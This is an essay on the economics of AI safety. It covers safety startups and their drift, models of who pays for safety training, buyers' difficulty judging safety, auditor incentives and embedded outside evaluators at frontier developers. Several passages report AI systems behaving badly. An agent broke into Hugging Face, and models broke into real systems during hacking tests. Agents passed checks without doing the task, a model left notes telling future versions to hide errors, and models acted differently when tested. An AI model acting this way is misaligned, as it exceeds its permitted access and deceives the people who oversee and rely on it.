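The critics are right about most of the startup money. WitnessAI, Vero, Dante, Zenity, Bay and Pluto all help companies control the AI in their own workplaces, and together they announced $296 million in funding in 2026. Irregular, which specialises in dangerous misuse, raised $80 million in 2025. The comparison is rough because it covers only a few companies and funding is not revenue. Alice and Gray Swan sell to both developers and ordinary businesses, but don't publish how much revenue comes from each.

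DSIT's research suggests the same. Most buyers of assurance wanted to protect their reputations, and demand was strongest in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, where companies already worry a lot about risk. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups worried about only a limited range of dangers. Companies can therefore learn little about which risks matter most from what consumers buy.

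Companies that protect their reputations can still protect other people. The business leaders DSIT surveyed thought mainly about AI causing physical, economic or psychological harm, which could then damage their company's reputation. A company will pay to avoid hurting a stranger if the stranger is likely to complain and people are likely to believe the complaint. This gives companies much more reason to prevent a patient's wrong diagnosis than a slow decline in public trust.

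The developers' tests are the best evidence that some companies pay for safety that protects outsiders. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all worked with Irregular. The developers may fear scandal or regulation, or their staff may care about the victims. But the developer decides which tests to order and what to do about the results, and an outsider who wants more testing has no way to buy it.

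Most of the other counterexamples also involve large or closely watched organisations. Police forces answer to courts and the public. OpenAI made its pledge while under scrutiny for a break-in by its own agent, and the essential services that accept its tools may later become paying customers. DNA makers know that a single disaster could ruin their whole industry. A small company that builds on a freely available model has much less to lose.

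### Drift, acquisition and dependence

A startup that sets out to prevent catastrophes may end up doing something else that pays better. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this "getting pulled sideways". *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026) gives the example of a company that sells safety tests to AI developers. The developers will pay more for tests of how capable their models are, and for simulated tasks to train them on. Soon most of the company's staff are helping to make models more powerful. Or the company finds too few developers to support it, and turns to other businesses with more ordinary problems.

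Hobbhahn worries about self-deception, because a founder can justify almost any profitable detour by saying that a bigger company will do more for safety later. A commenter on *There should be more alignment driven startups* concedes that safety startups may also pursue whatever appeals to investors instead of the work that matters most.

Haize Labs, which Leonard Tang co-founded in 2024, tested models and built safeguards for frontier developers and sold monitoring tools to large companies. In September 2026 it was bought by Beacon, a Toronto company that owns 45 software businesses. Its team will now work on AI for Beacon's companies, whose customers range from campgrounds to construction firms, according to *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026). Tang thinks that making AI useful to such businesses is the harder problem. That work may well be worth doing, but it has little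 to do with catastrophic risk.

Other buyers have been AI companies. OpenAI bought Promptfoo in March 2026. Software developers use Promptfoo's tools to test AI applications and compare models, including those of Anthropic and Google. RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) puts Promptfoo's value in 2025 at about $85.5 million. Promptfoo said that a quarter of Fortune 500 companies were using its tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Round-Up* (2026). In August, the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security and compliance tools, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). In October, Anthropic bought Opaque, whose technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while hardware protects it, as Kovacs (2026) reported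 in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*.

These three companies already sold security or testing to businesses, so their acquisitions are not examples of a lost mission. Being acquired may help their products spread. OpenAI is building Promptfoo's technology into its platform for AI agents and has said it will keep supporting the free tools. But a company that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's now relies on a tool that OpenAI owns. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, other developers could lose access to some of the best outside help with understanding their models. Anthropic might particularly mind, since it invested in an earlier Goodfire round (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*).

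Startups that stay independent may still depend on a few developers. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Irregular was worth $450 million when it raised its $80 million. Its best-known customers are few, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, kept working with it after the break-ins. If both had left, Irregular could not easily have replaced them, because so few companies train models like theirs. A tester that depends on so few customers has an obvious reason to keep them happy, which matters when outsiders rely on its findings.

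### Can drift be a good thing?

Mawby and Landes expect many safety startups to drift into making AI more capable or into neighbouring markets that grow faster, though they think drift can correct a poor original mission. A reader of their essay for BlueDot objected that AI safety companies have a very bad record of sticking to their purpose and almost always end up making things worse. One of the two replied that there were too few examples to call this a pattern. The same writer accepted Anthropic as the strongest example, since it began as a safety company and now speeds up frontier model development, but credited it with using its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

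Drift can correct a product that doesn't work or that solves a problem nobody has, but it is poor evidence about the worth of a mission whose benefits go to people other than the buyers. Suppose a startup develops a good test for whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, finds that only three developers will buy it, and switches to stopping chatbots from offering unauthorised discounts. The startup has learned that shops will pay more than developers, but nothing about whether the test was a good idea.

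Hobbhahn hopes that founders will not have to choose between serving ordinary customers and working on safety. A tool that stops today's coding agents from deleting a company's database might, with improvements, stop a much more capable agent from doing something worse. Ordinary customers would then pay for the practice that safety researchers need. Hobbhahn says the case for such products depends entirely on how much of the work carries over to more capable agents, and that a product is a distraction if too little does. Much of the work on access controls and monitoring probably will, since more capable agents will still have to act through ordinary computer systems. But agents that know how to hide what they are doing will be harder to catch, and startups get little practice with such agents by serving businesses.

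Apollo Research is now trying this itself. In January 2026 it changed from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and began developing software to monitor coding agents. Apollo Research (2026) says it will continue its research, partly with charitable funding, and will serve companies at the frontier before adapting its tools for a broader market. It has also kept its ties with developers, and in November it described a pilot that placed six of its evaluators at OpenAI for four months.

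To avoid drifting from its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of everything else. The first to hold the seat is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. This guarantees that one director can argue for the mission, but the other two can outvote that director unless the seat carries a veto.

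## When does profit lead companies to make their AI safer?

Even without a safety mission or a regulator, a company has a reason to make its AI safer if the safer version sells better. People dislike a chatbot that ignores their instructions, and businesses dislike one that insults their customers, so developers would fix both problems even if they cared only about money.

Some of the most profitable work in AI began as safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a training method, partly because they worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger, and it used much the same method to make ChatGPT.

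Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, therefore suggests thinking of safety as the neglected part, meaning precautions that don't help a company compete. The bank's chatbot filter doesn't count because it helps the bank compete, but a safeguard against biological weapons mostly does. Markets fail at safety by this definition, so the useful question is how large the neglected part is. It shrinks when buyers start to care about a danger or the law makes companies pay for it, and grows when AI becomes capable of harm that its users never notice.

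The business that pays for an AI model may also want different things from it than the people who use it. A shop wants its chatbot to make sales, while a shopper with a health problem wants honest advice. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) tested how AI models behave when a business puts commercial pressure on them. The models behaved safely without the pressure, but under it all but the safest failed catastrophically in 17% to 41% of the scenarios. Most were no more careful when the stakes were critical than when they were minor. In 124 cases a model made up safety claims, for example that doctors recommended a product, and in 37 it steered people away from medical advice. Models that follow instructions are worth more to the business, but in these tests following them made the models more dangerous to their users.

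### Who pays for safety training

Most businesses get their AI models from a developer, so either the developer or the business can pay to make the product safer. Tsoy, whose travel agencies worried about chatbots giving legal advice, works out how much each side will spend if everyone cares only about profit. One developer, the provider, supplies a model to several competing firms. The model cuts the firms' costs, but its mistakes damage their reputations or bring penalties. Safety training makes the mistakes rarer. Events happen in this order:

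1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do for itself.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data it uses. The provider's data helps every firm, but it is less relevant to each one than the firm's own data, such as a travel agency's records of real bookings. If the provider uses n units, they help each firm as much as n^ρ units of its own data would, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1/2, four units from the provider help as much as two of the firm's own. A provider that does no extra safety training has n = 1.

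A firm that adds k units of its own has a safety level of k + n^ρ. Its avoidable accident costs, per unit of sales, are b / (k + n^ρ)^β. Here b is the cost when the safety level is 1, and β is how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows. The firm adds data until the next unit would save less than it costs, which gives

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Each firm buys an amount k*, and k_m is the safety level it is willing to pay for on its own. The price of a unit of data is λ, and A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. A firm wants more safety when accidents cost more or data costs less. The exponent is there because each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. With β = 1, for example, doubling the cost of accidents raises k_m by only 41%. The "max" means a firm buys nothing if the provider has already supplied at least as much safety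 as the firm wants.

Suppose there are four travel agencies, ρ is 1/2, and each agency wants a safety level of 5. Data costs everyone the same. The agencies pay a flat subscription, and the provider has enough bargaining power to get half of what its training saves them.

| Provider's data (n) | Provider's spending | Each agency buys | Total spending | Extra fees the provider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
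| 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

The safety level is 5 in every row, and the cheapest way to reach it is for the provider to use four units. That would cost the provider 3 more and save the agencies 4 in total. But the provider would get only half of that saving, so it would spend 3 to earn 2. It therefore stays at n = 1, each agency buys 4 units, and total spending is 16 instead of 15. The agencies would be willing to cover the provider's loss, but each one bargains separately, and only after the provider has decided what to spend.

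In that example the provider's reluctance wastes a little money but doesn't make anyone less safe. The result is worse when the provider has many customers. Suppose there are 40 agencies that hardly compete, and β is 1. The provider earns half of the savings of all 40, so it uses about 40 units of data. Those are worth 6.3 units to each agency, more than the 5 the agency would have paid for itself, so the agencies buy nothing. Safety then depends entirely on the provider, which still gets only half of the benefit. If the provider and the agencies maximised their joint profit, they would choose a safety level of about 7.9. Because they don't, avoidable accidents are about 26% more common.

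Frontier developers have thousands of business customers, so this second outcome is probably usual for mistakes every business wants to avoid, such as insults. The first is more likely for specialised mistakes, such as getting an agency's cancellation terms wrong, because general training does little to prevent them.

### Competition between the firms that use AI

Competition generally leads downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other firms. The firm gains from taking those customers, but the industry as a whole does not.

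The firms may even spend more on safety than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, the companies' profits plus what consumers gain from the products. This happens when enough firms sell similar enough products. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, three firms are enough at 0.9, and it takes eight at 0.5. But market welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, so people who might get bad advice from a chatbot could reasonably want the extra spending.

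However, adding agencies reduces safety at first, because each new agency takes sales from the others, which then have less profit to protect and want a lower safety level. Once there are enough agencies, the provider has so many customers that it takes over the safety training, and further agencies increase safety.

Tsoy finds that AI providers earn more and spend more on safety when they charge firms a flat subscription instead of a fee for each use. A fee for each use raises a firm's costs and loses it sales, which reduces what the provider can earn from that firm.

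In Tsoy's extension with rival providers, firms can threaten to switch, which lowers the fees they pay but doesn't change spending on safety. This holds only if switching is difficult, since otherwise the providers would undercut each other until they earned nothing. If firms use a free model that anyone can download, safety is generally lower, because no provider is doing extra training for all of them. None of these companies gains by releasing a product first, so we can learn little from the results about races between frontier developers.

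### Standards, fines and subsidies

A minimum standard for the firms' finished products has no effect if they already meet it. If each of the four agencies has a safety level of 5 and the law requires 6, each will buy one more unit and the total cost will rise from 16 to 20. The provider will still do no extra training, although four units of it would have brought the total down to 19. The agencies might stop using AI if the standard is very strict.

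A standard for the provider's model, by contrast, can save money without making the products safer. If the law requires the provider to use four units of data, each agency buys three units instead of four, and the safety level stays at 5. To raise it, the law would have to require more than 25 units. Even 25 units would cost the provider 24 and bring in only 8 in extra fees, so the provider might leave the market instead. With 40 agencies, which buy no safety training themselves, a stricter standard for the provider does make the products safer.

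Fines work by making accidents more expensive. With β = 1, fines that doubled the cost of accidents would raise the four agencies' safety level from 5 to about 7.1 and cut avoidable accidents by 29%. The fines would also reduce profits, which might slow the use of AI.

Subsidies cost the government money but don't reduce profits. They should go to whoever is doing the safety training at the margin. Halving the agencies' price of data would have the same effect on safety as doubling the cost of accidents. Halving the provider's price would lead it to use four units, which would make the existing level of safety cheaper but not raise it. With 40 agencies, however, subsidizing the provider would improve safety. Tsoy suggests that governments could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

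It makes little difference to safety which company is liable for an accident. If a government moves some of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider charges the firms more and everyone spends the same on safety as before. This result, from Tsoy, assumes that the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee. Adding new liability usually increases safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the new costs may shrink the business so much that the companies spend less on safety.

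Economists disagree about whether weak safety rules can do harm. In a 2025 analysis with one provider and one firm, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy assumes that regulators can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly. Regulators would be wise to check how companies actually respond before relying on either result.

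### What Tsoy's analysis leaves out

Tsoy's formula for accident costs suits common mistakes that become steadily rarer with more training data. The analysis excludes catastrophes, and there is no reason to expect the formula to describe an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

In Tsoy's main analysis, only the downstream firms pay for accidents. The provider cares about safety because it can charge higher fees for a safer model, but accidents don't damage its reputation. In practice, they often do. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI got the bad publicity. Developers also sell chatbots directly to the public, so there is no other business to take the blame. Tsoy probably understates how much developers gain from preventing accidents that make the news.

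In an appendix, Tsoy counts direct harm to consumers and finds that it does not always justify more spending on safety. Fewer accidents make AI cheaper to use, so firms sell more, and the extra sales can bring more accidents because training cannot prevent them all. The hospital that started using AI only because it could buy a checker raises the same problem. Counting the harm does justify more spending if training can prevent most of the accidents.

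Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful, because companies can add other data to preserve its abilities. This is plausible for training that stops a model from insulting people or giving bad legal advice, but less plausible for training that makes it refuse questions about dangerous germs, since some of the people asking will be honest biologists.

### The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending

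Tsoy's formula for accident costs has the same form as one that economists have used for computer security since 2002. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect something like a list of customers. In one version of their model, the chance that an attack succeeds is

v / (αz + 1)^β

Here v is the chance without any extra protection, z is the amount spent, and α and β measure how well the spending works.

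Suppose that without added protection, every attack on a company succeeds and its expected loss is $400,000. With the values Gordon and Loeb use in an example, spending $100,000 on protection halves the expected loss to $200,000. Spending another $100,000 would reduce it only to about $133,000, a saving of about $67,000. The company maximizes its profit by spending $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss, and at that level half of the attacks still succeed.

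In a second version, very weak systems are extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend money on protection only if the chance of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the system is safe enough, and above it the spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. If clever users can nearly always trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, a profit-minded company might likewise decide that better safeguards aren't worth buying. That decision may be fine for the company, but it would leave the most vulnerable systems without extra protection.

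The Gordon–Loeb model's best-known result, a spending ceiling of about 37% of the expected loss, is a poor guide to how much society should spend on AI safety. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They also treat the number of attacks as fixed, whereas real attackers choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds to the defences, and finds that following the Gordon–Loeb model generally leads to too little protection. In some cases, the defender should spend as much as the whole potential loss.

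A company that wants to apply the ceiling to its AI agents must first estimate the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that this requires a record of what the agents did and which systems their actions affected. Without that record, the company cannot tell whether it is spending too much or too little, and it may waste money on elaborate checks of trivial actions.

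### Do customers pay for safer AI?

An accident costs a company more if it drives customers away, so companies have a stronger profit motive to make their AI safer when customers care about safety. The sales of companies like Gray Swan and WitnessAI show that some businesses will pay for protection. The evidence about consumers is more mixed, and much of it concerns privacy, the kind of safety that benefits the buyer most directly.

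*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and asked them to choose between hypothetical subscription plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop people from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to stop the company from training its models on them. They would pay more when the conversation was sensitive. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. One reason may be that about 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on what they wrote. Users most often gave price as their main reason for choosing a plan.

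People seem more willing to pay when they know exactly what they are getting. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. Their average bid was close to what the label was worth in theory. The researchers note that many real labels cannot offer such certainty.

Trust may bring in more customers without letting a company charge each of them more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents to help with work and everyday life. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something, but among those willing, trust did not significantly affect the amount. Winning more customers would still be valuable to a developer with hundreds of millions of users.

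Reassurance also has a limited effect on whether consumers use AI. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) found that about 84% of active users had at least two worries about chatbots but still used them every week. Among people who did not use chatbots, 51% said they would stay away even with a strong security guarantee. F-Secure sells security products, so it had no obvious reason to play down the value of a guarantee. These findings count against Ralston's claim that fear is holding AI back, at least for consumers.

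### Do customers switch to safer AI?

Consumers can easily leave a developer they dislike. The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used an average of 2.8 AI chat services each, and fewer than one in five used only one. Yet the most trusted service is far from the most popular. Zou found that 59% of people who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more, but only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. People who have never used Claude trust it much less than those who have, so a developer with a good record may gain customers slowly.

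The clearest case of users switching came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. OpenAI replaced Anthropic in a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Claude rose from 124th place in Apple's US app store on January 28 to first on February 28, according to Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in the store rose by 775% that day.

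Other things were also helping Claude. Weeks before the deal, Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that ChatGPT was losing ground. According to 9to5Mac, Claude first entered the top ten on February 13, after Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts attacked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. But Sensor Tower's figures imply that Claude had fallen out of the top 20 by February 22, so the adverts alone do not explain its rise to first place, and the military dispute probably did draw many people to Claude.

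It moved these customers because of what the companies were doing, though, not because one chatbot was safer to use. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes a boycott that had begun earlier over political donations and US immigration authorities' use of an OpenAI model. It is encouraging that many of these customers were objecting to harm that would fall on other people, but they were reacting to a public quarrel that was in the news for days. If a developer quietly skipped a test for biological weapons, customers wouldn't know to object.

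Customers can also punish a developer for making a model safer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that the newer models were cold and had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each, and scored 2,100 answers. The newer models were as empathetic as GPT-4o and significantly better at recognising when someone was in danger. They were also more cautious in some ways, which may be what users disliked. Users who are not in a crisis notice the caution every day, but they cannot see that the model would be more likely to recognise a crisis if they had one.

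## Can buyers tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one?

A business that uses a chatbot every day will soon notice if the chatbot quotes the wrong prices, but has almost no way to tell whether the model has a small chance of doing something terrible. The developer's assurance that the model is safe doesn't help much, since a careless developer will say the same.

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden quality can ruin a market, using the example of second-hand cars. The owner of a car knows whether it is a "lemon", or bad car, but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer what the average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the cars still on sale get worse on average and buyers offer even less.

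Suppose an accounting firm wants an AI agent to process invoices. An agent that never made mistakes would be worth $110,000 a year to the firm. A safe agent's mistakes cost the firm $10,000 a year and an unsafe agent's cost $60,000, so the firm would pay up to $100,000 a year for the safe agent and $50,000 for the unsafe one. The safe agent needs more testing, so it costs its developer $80,000 a year to supply, while the unsafe one costs $40,000. If the firm could tell them apart, it might buy the safe agent for $90,000 a year, which would leave the firm and the developer each $10,000 better off.

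But if half of the agents on sale are safe and the firm can't tell which, it will pay no more than the average value, $75,000. Nobody can afford to supply a safe agent at that price, even though buyers would have paid what it costs if they could identify it. Only unsafe agents stay on the market, and buyers who realise this pay no more than $50,000. Safe agents would stay on the market if they made up at least 60% of those on sale, because the average agent would then be worth at least $80,000.

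Economists call this process adverse selection. AI developers can also stay in the market, skip the extra testing and save $40,000 a year. When buyers can't see quality, careful developers can therefore stop doing the extra testing without any of them going out of business.

Akerlof's car owners know what they are selling, but AI developers often don't, so even an honest developer may be unable to warn buyers of a fault. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and found three break-ins into real systems. In August, while collecting records for an outside evaluator, it found a fourth in a batch that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, says that the company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's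 reading of the company's own report, points out that Anthropic had also overlooked an eleven-month gap in its filters, and that the discovery made it reassess its past risk from chemical and biological weapons.

### Reputation and ratings

Akerlof noted that markets develop remedies, such as brand names and guarantees, for buyers' inability to see quality. A brand name works when bad experiences are common enough for customers to notice them and tell each other. For example, a chatbot that insults one customer in a thousand will soon have a bad reputation.

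Buyers can learn very little from reputation about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a safe model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and an unsafe one has a 1% chance. After ten years, 99% of the safe models and 90% of the unsafe ones would still have clean records. If a buyer initially thought a model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, ten clean years should raise their estimate that it is safe from 50% to only 52%. Buyers have even less evidence in practice, because developers replace their models long before ten years pass.

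Ratings can give buyers information faster. Gray Swan, which sells testing to AI developers, has published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat by passing a check without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, 0.8% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time and several rivals' models cheated more than 10% of the time. An accounting firm could use such figures, though it should know that OpenAI and Anthropic are both customers of Gray Swan.

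Other ratings judge whole companies. The nonprofit SaferAI scored developers' written safety plans against 65 criteria in 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Anthropic scored highest, with 35 out of 100. It also got the highest grade, a C+, from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). These ratings can shame a company that has no plan, but a plan is mostly a set of promises. Meta overtook Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scores less than a year after scoring half as much, which suggests that such scores can change much faster than a company's safety does.

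A safety test can also give a high score to the wrong behaviour. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail a user in a crisis. Anthropic gives this example in its advice on safety tests, which Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

### Warranties

With a warranty, the buyer doesn't have to judge quality. If each developer promises to cover the accounting firm's losses from its agent's mistakes, either agent is worth $110,000 to the firm. But the promise raises the cost of supplying the safe agent to $90,000 and the unsafe one to $100,000. At any price between $90,000 and $100,000, only the safe agent's developer makes money, so competition should drive the unsafe one out.

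AI companies do make some promises of this kind. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have agreed to defend many of their business customers if copyright owners sue over what the AI produced. Promises to pay for wrong answers are much rarer. One difficulty is that the customer's own carelessness may have caused the loss, for example if nobody at the firm checked a $2 million invoice before the AI agent paid it.

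Warranties help much less with hidden failures, because a customer has to notice a loss to claim for it. An agent that quietly sent client files to an outsider might never trigger a payment. A warranty against catastrophe also cannot separate careful developers from reckless ones, because the developer pays nothing until the catastrophe happens, and a developer that would be bankrupt by then can offer the warranty as cheaply as anyone.

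### Certification

A certifier tests a product against a written standard and awards a label if it passes. This works well for failures that a tester can reproduce. To be 95% confident that a bank's chatbot leaks data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 test conversations without a leak. A computer can run those in a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million conversations, which is still possible. But these figures hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and nobody knows what a realistic sample of attempts to take control of a data centre would look like.

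Many standards don't involve testing the product. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. A company can earn the certificate by having sensible procedures, and the certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

Certification is weakest when someone is trying to cheat. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. The cars passed every required test, but on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

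An AI model may hide its own faults, even if no one at the company wants it to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Earlier research by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A tester who sees only a model's answers can't easily rule this out. The main argument for audits inside the company is that an auditor who can also read the training records and talk to the engineers has a better chance of doing so.

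### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays has an obvious reason to go easy on it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. Some plants, chosen at random, went on hiring and paying auditors as usual. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

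- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditors' fee was fixed and came from a central fund.
- Engineers from other institutions repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Because the experiment made all four changes at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

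The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, and AI auditors surely do too. The result should apply best to ordinary failures, because a second laboratory can rerun a test of how often a chatbot leaks data, just as an engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again. But nobody can use a repeat measurement to check an auditor's estimate of the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. The Gujarat auditors mostly knew how to get the right answer and didn't report it, whereas an AI auditor may be honest and still wrong. Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution, a regulator with the power to close plants, and enough auditors to assign them at random, but very few organisations can audit a frontier AI developer.

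Some of those few refuse the developers' money. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, takes none, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is accepting only the cost of computing, equipment and desks for its current work at OpenAI. This removes the conflict that Duflo and colleagues studied, but some of the most independent AI auditing therefore comes from outside the market. Other evaluators have more to gain from a good relationship with developers. Apollo Research plans to sell monitoring software to frontier companies. OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that Goodfire's current role at OpenAI resembles contract work.

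Nonprofits still depend on developers for access, and their staff may later want jobs at those companies. A co-author of a METR report on Anthropic received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work.

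### METR's verdict on Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best test so far of what outside experts can establish about a frontier developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of their training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

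After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

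An earlier review ended similarly. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

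In November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR again agreed that the risk was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also estimated that AI was helping Anthropic develop models very roughly twice as fast as before. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic removed the most important evidence for that estimate from the public report because it might have helped competitors. Readers who could not simply trust Anthropic now have to trust METR instead, which is an improvement, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

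A finding that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe doesn't help buyers choose between developers either, because a reckless developer with an equally weak model would get the same result. The finding may soon be out of date, too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

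### What outside assessors may see and publish

In September 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic set out its terms in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November, introducing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them described their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

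| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and some details of model design | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can redact a few narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Agreed models and training records, and employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
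| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of a model from OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | Its findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Its findings on released models only, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

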